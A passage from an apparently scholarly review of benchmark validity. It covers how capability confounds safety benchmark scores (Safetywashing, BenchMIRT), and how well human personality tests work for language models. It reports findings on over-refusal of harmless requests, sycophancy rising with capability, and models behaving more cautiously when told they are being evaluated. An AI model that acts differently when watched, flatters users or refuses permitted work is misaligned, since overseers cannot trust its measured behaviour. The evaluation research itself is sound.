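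Zhu suggests that anyone who builds a new benchmark should run both tests. According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both adds a construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with the others beyond the general index, and one that fails both is another measure of the general trend of progress. But passing both tests does not establish a new construct, because a separate factor could come from a shared question format, as Campbell and Fiske warned. A benchmark that measures something new could also fail the predictive test because no existing benchmark predicts its scores well. Zhu recognises this case and says such a benchmark needs an outside criterion.

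The economic benchmarks passed only the predictive test. This result justifies listing their scores separately on a leaderboard, but not the claim that they measure a professional ability distinct from general capability.

### Removing the effect of size

The general factor might reflect only model size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The scores came from 19 sets of puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. Scores on two sets that both involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on a set about sports and a set about working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

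Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of puzzles, to predict a model's score from its size alone:

$$B = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + \exp[-\alpha(\log n - \beta)]}$$

Here $B$ is the predicted score, $n$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is the score from random guessing. The constant $\beta$ sets the size at which scores start to rise quickly, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply they rise. Subtracting the predicted score from the real one leaves the part that size doesn't explain. Between pairs of benchmarks, these remainders had an average correlation of 0.48, and a few of the correlations had become slightly negative.

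So size accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation. Some of the remainder may still be due to scale, because two models with equally many parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. Still, Kearns goes too far in calling the general factor a proxy for scale. An ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's own model, which included size and rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve, split it into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the rescaling but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size therefore made hardly any difference, and the split, which came from the rescaling, is little evidence that the general factor reflects scale.

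### One ability, a trend or a product of the sample?

The simplest interpretation of the general factor is that models differ in one real ability that nearly every task draws on. This would explain why an average of eleven benchmarks predicts a twelfth so well. One candidate is skill at predicting fresh text, which closely matched how Zhang and colleagues' base models later ranked on benchmarks.

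But a general factor can appear without a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If there were 100 unrelated, equally important skills and each test drew on a random 80 of them, two tests would share 64 skills on average, so their scores would correlate at about 64/80, or 0.80. That is almost exactly the average correlation on Zhu's leaderboard, even though the example includes no general ability. Another theory in psychology holds that separate abilities help one another develop, which would also make them rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary, which is easy to demonstrate, from the general factor as a cause, which correlations alone can't establish.

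Scores may also rise together because newer and larger models are better at everything. Suppose models A and B in the invented table came out in 2024, and C and D in 2026. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, algebra and law correlate at −1 and coding correlates at 0 with both, so the general factor came entirely from the gap between the two years.

In real data, removing the trend over time weakens the correlations between benchmarks but doesn't eliminate them. Krakauer removed a straight-line date trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation along the main dimension fell from 90% to 77%. Together with Kearns's drop from 0.64 to 0.48, this suggests that the trend explains part of the correlation, but usually the smaller part.

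The trend can also reflect real gains in ability. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. But reading and arithmetic also improve with age, and ten-year-olds really do read better than six-year-olds. Removing the effect of date or size from benchmark scores therefore removes genuine improvement along with anything spurious. It can still show whether scores on two benchmarks are correlated among models of the same age or size, which a buyer choosing between this month's releases needs to know.

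Good evidence also supports the third reading, that the factor depends on which models and tests are in the sample. When Zhu kept one configuration of each base model instead of all of them, the first factor's share of the shared variation rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, although the scores came from the same leaderboard on the same day. Krakauer found that the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies had begun to specialise. That may be right, but each period had only seven models with complete scores, so one or two unusual models could produce such a change.

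The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated only 0.09. A leaderboard with many such puzzles might have a much weaker general factor. But with only ten models tested, the true correlation could be above 0.6.

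The studies are also less independent than they look, and their agreement partly reflects their use of the same few collections of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues took their standard scores from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu did, and Kearns used a later version of the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used.

A mixture of the three readings fits the results best. Scores share a trend, the size of the factor depends on the sample, and much of the agreement remains after researchers adjust for date or model size. This remaining agreement makes an overall index useful for prediction. Researchers don't yet know whether it comes from one ability or many overlapping ones, and factor analysis of more leaderboards is unlikely to settle the question. It would be more informative to change one part of a model's training and track which scores move.

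### Starting from a theory

Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis to find the factors first and named them afterwards, which makes the names hard to prove wrong. They called one of their three factors "comprehension", but it covered tests of specialist knowledge, common sense and deduction as well as reading.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes the reverse order, in which researchers first write down how the ability they care about relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities. These relations form the network that Cronbach and Meehl described. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top.

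The next step is to build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and to check that independently built benchmarks of the same task agree. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Researchers then compare that score's correlations with those the theory predicts. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results don't match the predictions, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

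Kearns objects to importing whole theories from human psychology because language models, unlike people, can memorise thousands of leaked test questions and improve predictably with their number of parameters. Freiesleben agrees that the human theory may need revising for language models, but wants to start with it because readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. That is a good reason to state the theory and test it, but not to expect it to hold. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort 12 tests by the same theory and failed, which suggests that it may not hold, but the result is ambiguous because nobody had built those tests to fit the theory.

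A more practical problem is that scores on nearly all benchmarks correlate with each other. A prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence would probably fail on any large leaderboard, even if both benchmarks were excellent. Researchers would do better to predict which correlations should be higher than others, and which should remain after controlling for the models' release dates and sizes. These predictions could still fail, but a general tendency for scores to rise together wouldn't be enough to refute them.

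### What a benchmark's name adds

In Zhu's data, three factors from the other eleven benchmarks explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores. Someone who already knows a model's scores on those eleven therefore learns fairly little about how it ranks from its GDPval score. Most of the GDPval result is not separate evidence of a separate talent, although the words "professional work" in a headline make it sound that way. The same doubt applies to a benchmark with "safety" in its name if its scores track capability.

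A high GDPval score is direct evidence that judges liked a model's work on that benchmark's professional tasks. Being able to predict the score from other benchmarks doesn't weaken that evidence, but it can't replace the test either. The prediction holds on average for the configurations Zhu studied, and a company could raise a model's other scores by training it heavily on science questions without improving its professional work.

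The name matters most when a model's score is far from the prediction. In Zhu's data, a version of xAI's Grok 4.3 that answers without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other results predicted, more than three times the typical error. Some of that gap may be luck, since Zhu picked out the biggest misses among 96 configurations. But a firm choosing between this model and another with the same overall average would have a reason to try it on some of the firm's own work.

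## Telling improvement in the targeted property from improvement in related abilities

A developer's new model scores ten points higher than the previous one on an honesty benchmark. The new model may be more honest. It may also just be better at following long questions and recalling facts, which would raise its score on nearly any benchmark. A simple equation shows why the score can't settle which of these happened:

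$$S = aG + bT + e$$

In the equation $S = aG + bT + e$, $S$ is the score, $G$ is general ability, $T$ is the targeted property (here honesty), and $e$ is noise. If $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.3, the score rises by 0.7 when ability rises by one unit and honesty stays the same. Honesty alone would have to rise by about 2.3 units to have the same effect. The score would also rise by 0.7 if ability rose by 1.3 units while honesty fell by 0.7.

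A researcher who has a separate measure of honesty can test a group of models on all three and ask whether the score tracks honesty among models of equal ability. The usual tool is the partial correlation, which removes from both the score and the honesty measure whatever a straight line can predict from ability, then correlates what is left:

$$r_{ST\cdot G} = \frac{r_{ST} - r_{SG}\,r_{TG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SG}^2)(1 - r_{TG}^2)}}$$

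If score and honesty correlate at 0.60, score and ability at 0.80, and honesty and ability at 0.70, this gives

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.64)(1 - 0.49)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09$$

A correlation of 0.60 between benchmark scores and honesty would look respectable in a benchmark paper, but it falls to 0.09 among models of equal ability. That second estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.44, so the benchmark might still track honesty moderately well. And if the ability measure is noisy, the formula removes too little of ability's influence.

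The formula can also remove too much. For example, a test might target the habit of checking one's work. A model that checks its answers does better at mathematics, coding and most other things, so the habit raises general ability, which raises the score. If that were the only route, the habit and the score would correlate at 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56, and the partial correlation would be zero even though checking had helped to raise the score. The same numbers would appear if ability produced both the habit and the score and the habit had no effect, so we can't distinguish the two cases from correlations alone.

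Researchers rarely have a good separate measure of the targeted property, since they would have little need for the benchmark if they did. So most studies only calculate how strongly the score correlates with ability.

### The *Safetywashing* study

The best-known study of this kind is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Its title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

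They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models. A model's position on the component is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

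For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's correlation with the capability scores, which compares how the two measures rank the models. They write the results as percentages, so 78.7% means a correlation of 0.787.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
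| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, graded by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −28.4% to −42.8% |
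| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes, when the text doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were supposed to measure alignment with human preferences, but people prefer competent answers, so a more capable model will usually do better on both.

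Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. This comparison is slightly misleading because a benchmark usually correlates more with the component than with another single benchmark. If the component accounts for 70.8% of the variance, the typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about 84%, since the square root of 0.708 is about 0.84. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena is well below it. With only 26 models, the confidence interval around Chatbot Arena's 62.1% runs from roughly 30% to 80%. So the study shows that Chatbot Arena depends on capability, but not that it is just another capability benchmark.

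The meaning of a BBQ score can depend on which questions it covers. BBQ has two versions of each question. In the first, the text doesn't reveal which of two people did something, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the second, the text contains the answer, so the model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on the second version correlated with capability at 76.8%. BBQ includes these questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

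A strongly negative correlation means something different from a low one. A model scores higher on WMDP when it *doesn't* know dangerous facts about biology, chemistry and computer security. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing, which is true in the sense that a more capable model won't get a better score by default. But a correlation of −87.5% with capability means that WMDP is largely a capability test with the scoring reversed, so a developer could improve its score by releasing a less capable model.

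A correlation also doesn't measure how much a score changes. If ten models score between 70.0 and 70.9 in order of ability, the correlation is 100%, but no company could advertise a rise of 0.9 points as a breakthrough. The size of the change depends on $a$ in the equation, the number of points that a unit of ability adds. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), in which adamk, Ren and colleagues summarized the study. adamk largely agreed, replying that the paper had concentrated on correlations to have one standard measure for all the benchmarks.

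### BenchMIRT and the questions inside a benchmark

*Safetywashing* assigned one correlation to each benchmark or part of a benchmark. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute known as Ai2, released a method that works on single questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the abilities of test takers and the properties of questions together. With two abilities, a common form is

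$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 - d)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $d$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are how strongly the chance of passing depends on each ability. They are the single-question equivalents of $a$ and $b$, which apply to a whole score.

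Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning and ten come from Ai2's own safety suite. The method was not given these categories, but it found two main dimensions that matched them fairly well, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning.

Some benchmarks did not fit their labels. BBQ followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. In Ai2's example, a question about a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who before age bias can matter. WMDP also followed reasoning, but in the opposite direction, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' result from different models and a different method. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions followed safety, but its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a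 Wonderful World", did so much less.

Half of WildJailbreak consists of jailbreaks that make harmful requests, and the other half consists of harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Scores on the harmful half tracked safety, while scores on the harmless half tracked general reasoning more closely, perhaps because a model has to work out that a suspicious-looking request is innocent. If a new model gained 10 points on the harmless half and none on the harmful half, an equally weighted average would rise by 5 points. A reader who saw only the average could easily think the model had become better at refusing dangerous requests.

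Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions each time, so the fitting procedure is stable. But the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, as the general factor does. An analysis of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks has a good chance of producing one dimension for each group, and the name "safety" is Ai2's interpretation.

A study with a different set of benchmarks suggests that "safety" covers several properties. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common dimensions in 134 of them. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers called the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warned that these names summarise a statistical pattern and are not necessarily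 validated constructs. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01), so a model that scores higher on Ai2's safety dimension may have become stricter without becoming more truthful.

Results for single questions also need caution because AI researchers have many more questions than models, whereas educational testers usually have thousands of test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half. On the AdvBench benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises the same general concern, that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of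 human testing. The broad split between WildJailbreak's halves is more believable than any one question's weight because it averages over many questions.

### Comparing many models is different from changing one

Both studies compared existing models. Such comparisons show which scores tend to correlate, but a developer who credits a training method with an improvement is making a claim about the effect of changing a model.

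A reader, shash42, raised this problem in the comments on LessWrong. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. If developers put more safety work into their newer models, safety scores will rise with capability even if capability does nothing for safety. And if they start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn from negative to positive. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and may not hold for other models, but saw them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

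Later results support this caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment among 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero.

A measure can even be misleading across models but good for judging a change to one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the quality of stated probabilities, with lower scores being better. For a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, a simple version of the score splits into two parts:

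$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The Brier score combines calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, with a second part that depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.10. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

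Now suppose the developer of the overconfident model adjusts it to say 90% instead of 100%. Its accuracy stays the same, and its Brier score falls from 0.10 to 0.09 entirely because its calibration improved. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but they don't trust researchers to keep to that use, because researchers have often stopped following such norms once a measure became popular. They prefer benchmarks that control for ability by design.

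In medicine, confusing the two kinds of evidence has led to deaths. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, took patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Extra heartbeats were a surrogate marker, something easy to measure that stood in for what doctors cared about. The marker did correlate with death, and the drugs did improve it, but they also caused fatal heart rhythms. Similarly, even if models that refuse more harmful requests cause less harm on the whole, training a model to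 refuse more would not necessarily make it less harmful. It might only learn to refuse requests that contain words like "bomb".

### Evidence that the property itself improved

The developer from the start of this section says that special honesty training caused the ten-point gain. The cleanest test is a comparison at matched ability. The developer makes two copies of one model and gives both the same amount of extra training, one on honesty examples and the other on ordinary text. If the copies still do equally well on capability benchmarks, $G$ is about the same for both and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

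$$S_1 - S_2 = b(T_1 - T_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

A nine-point difference then can't come from general ability. Several pairs of copies would be better than one, because training runs differ by chance.

Outsiders usually can't train copies, but they can compare models of similar ability from different companies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA differed in safety. After adjustment for capability, the organisation that made a model accounted for about a third of the variation in one safety ranking and over half in another. So something besides capability matters a good deal, but this comparison can't identify it, since companies differ in their training data, their filters and much else.

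When there is no close match, a researcher can check whether the gain is larger than ability predicts. Suppose that among 30 earlier models, each extra point on a capability index went with 0.9 points on the honesty benchmark, and that such predictions are typically off by 4 points. The new model is 10 points higher on the index, so ability alone predicts a gain of about 9. The actual gain of 10 is well within the typical error. A gain of 21 would be 12 points above the prediction, or three times the typical error, and ability would be a poor explanation for it. The prediction is less reliable for the most capable new models because it extrapolates beyond the earlier data.

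Even when an honesty score rises more than predicted, the gain could come from practice on similar questions, as most of the newer models' lead on GSM8K did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study. A control test can help distinguish such a gain from a gain in honesty. A good control has the same format and demands as the main test but doesn't involve the targeted property. If honesty training raises both the honesty score and the score on a test of ordinary facts in the same format by 12 points more than predicted, the model has probably become better at that kind of test.

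The obvious control for a benchmark of harmful requests is a set of harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise an average of safety scores by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

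Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that builds in this control. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, such as requests about cyberattacks, and combines the refusal rate on the harmful ones with the compliance rate on the harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. This is a clear improvement over refusal rates alone, because a model that refuses everything no longer gets the top score. But a combined score still has the problem of WildJailbreak's two halves, since a model might gain by getting better at recognising harmless requests. Anyone who claims that a model has become better at refusing dangerous requests should give the two rates separately. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through the companies' own services and open models without any added safety filters, so part of a closed model's lead could come from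 a filter.

A claim that the targeted property improved is stronger if the gain also appears on a measure that doesn't share the benchmark's questions, format or grader. For honesty, the developer could give the model real programming work and count how often it admits that its code failed. It also helps if the model can't easily tell that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a prompt saying that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the models followed this prompt on every HarmBench question, their estimated safety rose by a median of 1.69 units. For a typical question that a model would otherwise refuse half the time, that raises the chance of refusal to about 84%. The models had not been retrained and could return to their old behaviour once the prompt was removed.

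Research on brain training shows why an independent measure is worth the trouble. In a 2010 study by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people practised mental tasks on a computer for six weeks. They improved at every task they practised, but the researchers found no evidence that this carried over to other tests, even closely related ones. A large 2016 review of the field by the psychologist Daniel Simons and colleagues found plenty of evidence that training improved performance on the practised tasks, less that it improved performance on similar tasks, and little that it improved thinking in everyday life. A company that reported only the practised tasks would have had genuine gains to report, but those gains wouldn't have shown that training helped customers remember names or do better at work, which was mostly what they wanted.

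Few developers will have all of this evidence. A matched comparison with a clear result is stronger evidence than a gain that exceeds a prediction, because it accounts for ability directly. It still needs a control or an independent measure, because the copy trained on honesty examples may have learned the test's format.

### When the property grows with ability

A good objection to adjusting scores for ability is that a property can be real and important even if it grows with ability. A model that knows more about drug interactions will warn patients about more of them, and it doesn't matter to a patient whether the warning came from general knowledge or from special safety training. Subtracting the effect of ability from the score would remove what made the model safer for this purpose.

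Some evidence suggests that ability helps with certain kinds of safety, but not enough to make agents reliably safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks, with both harmless users and users who try to manipulate them. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among the closed commercial models. The comparison leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so an agent doesn't look safe just because it couldn't do anything. But leaving out these runs may make weaker agents look safer than they are, if they mostly fail on the difficult and risky tasks. Some open models still acted on assumptions they hadn't checked and gave in to manipulation.

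If a test for dangerous drug interactions is sound, a developer can use it to say that its new model misses fewer of them than the old one, whatever the reason. To credit its safety training, the developer also needs evidence that the improvement would not have happened without that training. Ren and colleagues advise developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has improved relative to capability. That standard is too strict for someone choosing a model to answer patients' questions, but it makes more sense for a developer who wants credit for safety research or a funder deciding which research to pay for.

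adamk and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models become more capable, and leave the rest to the people who are improving capabilities anyway. This is sensible if the correlation between benchmark scores and capability continues, but it may not. They note that TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models than among later ones. They also acknowledge that a high correlation might mean a benchmark doesn't measure the property people are worried about.

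TruthfulQA illustrates that last possibility. A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that learns more facts will give more truthful answers even if it is no more honest. Its score on a test of misconceptions will rise, and its developer can fairly claim that it has become more truthful. But the same test can't detect a model that knows the right answer and gives a different one to please the user. In Ren and colleagues' data, that kind of sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

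The word "safer" can mislead because one gain in ability can improve some safety properties and worsen others. The knowledge of chemistry that helps a model warn a patient against combining two drugs may also help someone make a poison. A developer with good evidence about the warnings can claim that they have improved, but would need separate evidence to claim that the model is safer overall.

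## Tests made for people and given to AI models

Researchers have given language models tests made for people, including psychological questionnaires, intelligence tests and professional exams. The questionnaires ask people to describe themselves by rating statements such as "I am always prepared" from "disagree" to "agree", and a developer could ask a model about its honesty in the same way. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's results on the bar exam for lawyers and several university entrance exams, next to those of human candidates.

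Many tests made for people have far longer validation histories than any AI benchmark. But that evidence is about people, and relies on facts about them that examiners never have to check.

Tests made for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI models. One is that memory is limited. A statistics exam can cover a year's course in 20 questions because students find it easier to learn the methods than to memorise the answer to every question they might face. Another is that test-takers know themselves fairly well. Someone who rates herself as untidy has observed her own habits and will probably give the same rating next month. A third is that abilities usually occur together. A driving examiner doesn't check whether candidates can tell a child from a postbox, because anyone who can read road signs and park a car can do that too. Software that can park a car might not be able to tell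 them apart.

### Measurement invariance

A test is measurement invariant between two groups if test takers with the same amount of the property have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

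$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the answer, $\xi$ is the property, $y$ is some amount of it, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution of answers. If the equation holds and we know how skilled a test taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model doesn't change the answers we should expect.

Suppose an exam question describes a box with 4 red balls and 6 blue ones, and asks how likely it is that two balls drawn at random are both red. Students have to work out the answer, 4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15, and half of those with a certain level of skill in probability get it right. Suppose a group of models has exactly the same skill, but 60% of them have seen the question and can recall the answer. Half of the others work it out, so 80% of the models get it right. The question is not invariant, because the two groups have the same skill but different distributions of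 answers. If the examiner changes the box to 7 red balls and 9 blue ones, recall no longer helps and the models' success rate falls to 50%.

Researchers often use a linear version of the idea, in which the score on question $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Recalling the answer makes a question easier, which raises the intercept $\alpha_i$, the score of a test taker with average skill. It also lowers the loading $\lambda_i$, which is how much the score depends on skill, because models that recall the answer would get it right with no skill. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that comparing the average scores of people and models requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. If the intercepts differ, a higher average may only mean that the questions were easier for one group.

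Small changes to a question can reveal differences between how people and models answer it. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could recognize someone else's false belief about where an object was. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was on a box instead of in it. People notice at once that an object on a box is in plain view.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, a ten-point gain in law therefore counts almost six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. Training a model on more legal text raises its MMLU score, but few people would say that it makes the model more generally intelligent.

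### Personality questionnaires

Most personality studies of AI models use the Big Five, a theory that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its questionnaires measure each trait with statements worded in both directions, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted".

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. They flipped the scores on the items worded in the opposite direction, so that a 5 became a 1, and subtracted the average of those items from the average of the others. A consistent respondent gets near 0, as the average person did, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. GPT-4 got 0.6, which is higher than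 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5, which hardly any people do.

A model that agrees with every item on a personality test can get average scores that look human. If it answers 4 on a 5-point scale to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", reverse scoring turns the second answer into a 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the scale. Human averages are usually near the middle too, so a researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that the model had an ordinary human personality.

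In a second experiment, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times while playing characters with descriptions such as "I love to hike". People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five clean groups, one for each trait, but none of the three models produced that pattern. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports a similar failure for OpenAI models.

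Sühr, Dorner and colleagues later ran the questionnaire on GPT-4 100 times without any characters. A statement about being inventive, which should measure openness, had a loading on openness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so openness accounted for 36% of the variation in the people's answers and only 6% in the model's. But the 100 runs all came from one model, which makes the comparison with 470 different people less convincing. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small variations between attempts probably wouldn't group into five traits either. Factor analysis needs a population, and researchers haven't settled whether a model is more like a population or an individual.

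The most favourable study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), also used characters. It tested 18 models, combining 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with different instructions and answer formats to get 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, and correlations between different traits were much lower. Models without instruction training did badly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average same-trait correlation of 0.00, while its chat version reached 0.82.

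Serapio-García and colleagues also checked the scores against 11 outside measures, such as aggression for agreeableness, and for larger instruction-trained models the results mostly resembled those for people. But the outside measures were also questionnaires. A model trained on text about people could have learned that agreeable characters rarely report getting into fights, and answer both questionnaires to match. The study is therefore good evidence that these models can play a character consistently across questionnaires, but it provides little evidence about how a model behaves when nobody has given it a biography.

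The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because a model can consistently tend to agree with statements and still have scores that vary with the character. Versions of GPT-3.5 appear in both studies. The model agreed with opposite statements in one, and its two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 in the other.

### Do the answers match behaviour?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Some of the usual checks gave similar results for models and people. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers about as often as people's, and models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). The models did less well when the order of the answer options was reversed, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers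 on the sexism test.

Jung and colleagues then gave 16 of the models ordinary tasks. They asked for reference letters for men and women, for advice on moral dilemmas, and for neighbourhoods that would suit a white or a Black person moving to an American city. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the tests tended to show more bias in the tasks.

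The housing results are the more troubling of the two. Jung and colleagues rated neighbourhoods on an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar measures, and calculated how much better the recommendations were for white users. The gap was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter version, although larger models within a family tended to get lower racism scores on the questionnaire. One explanation Jung and colleagues suggest is that a blunt statement about race or women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a flat in Chicago doesn't.

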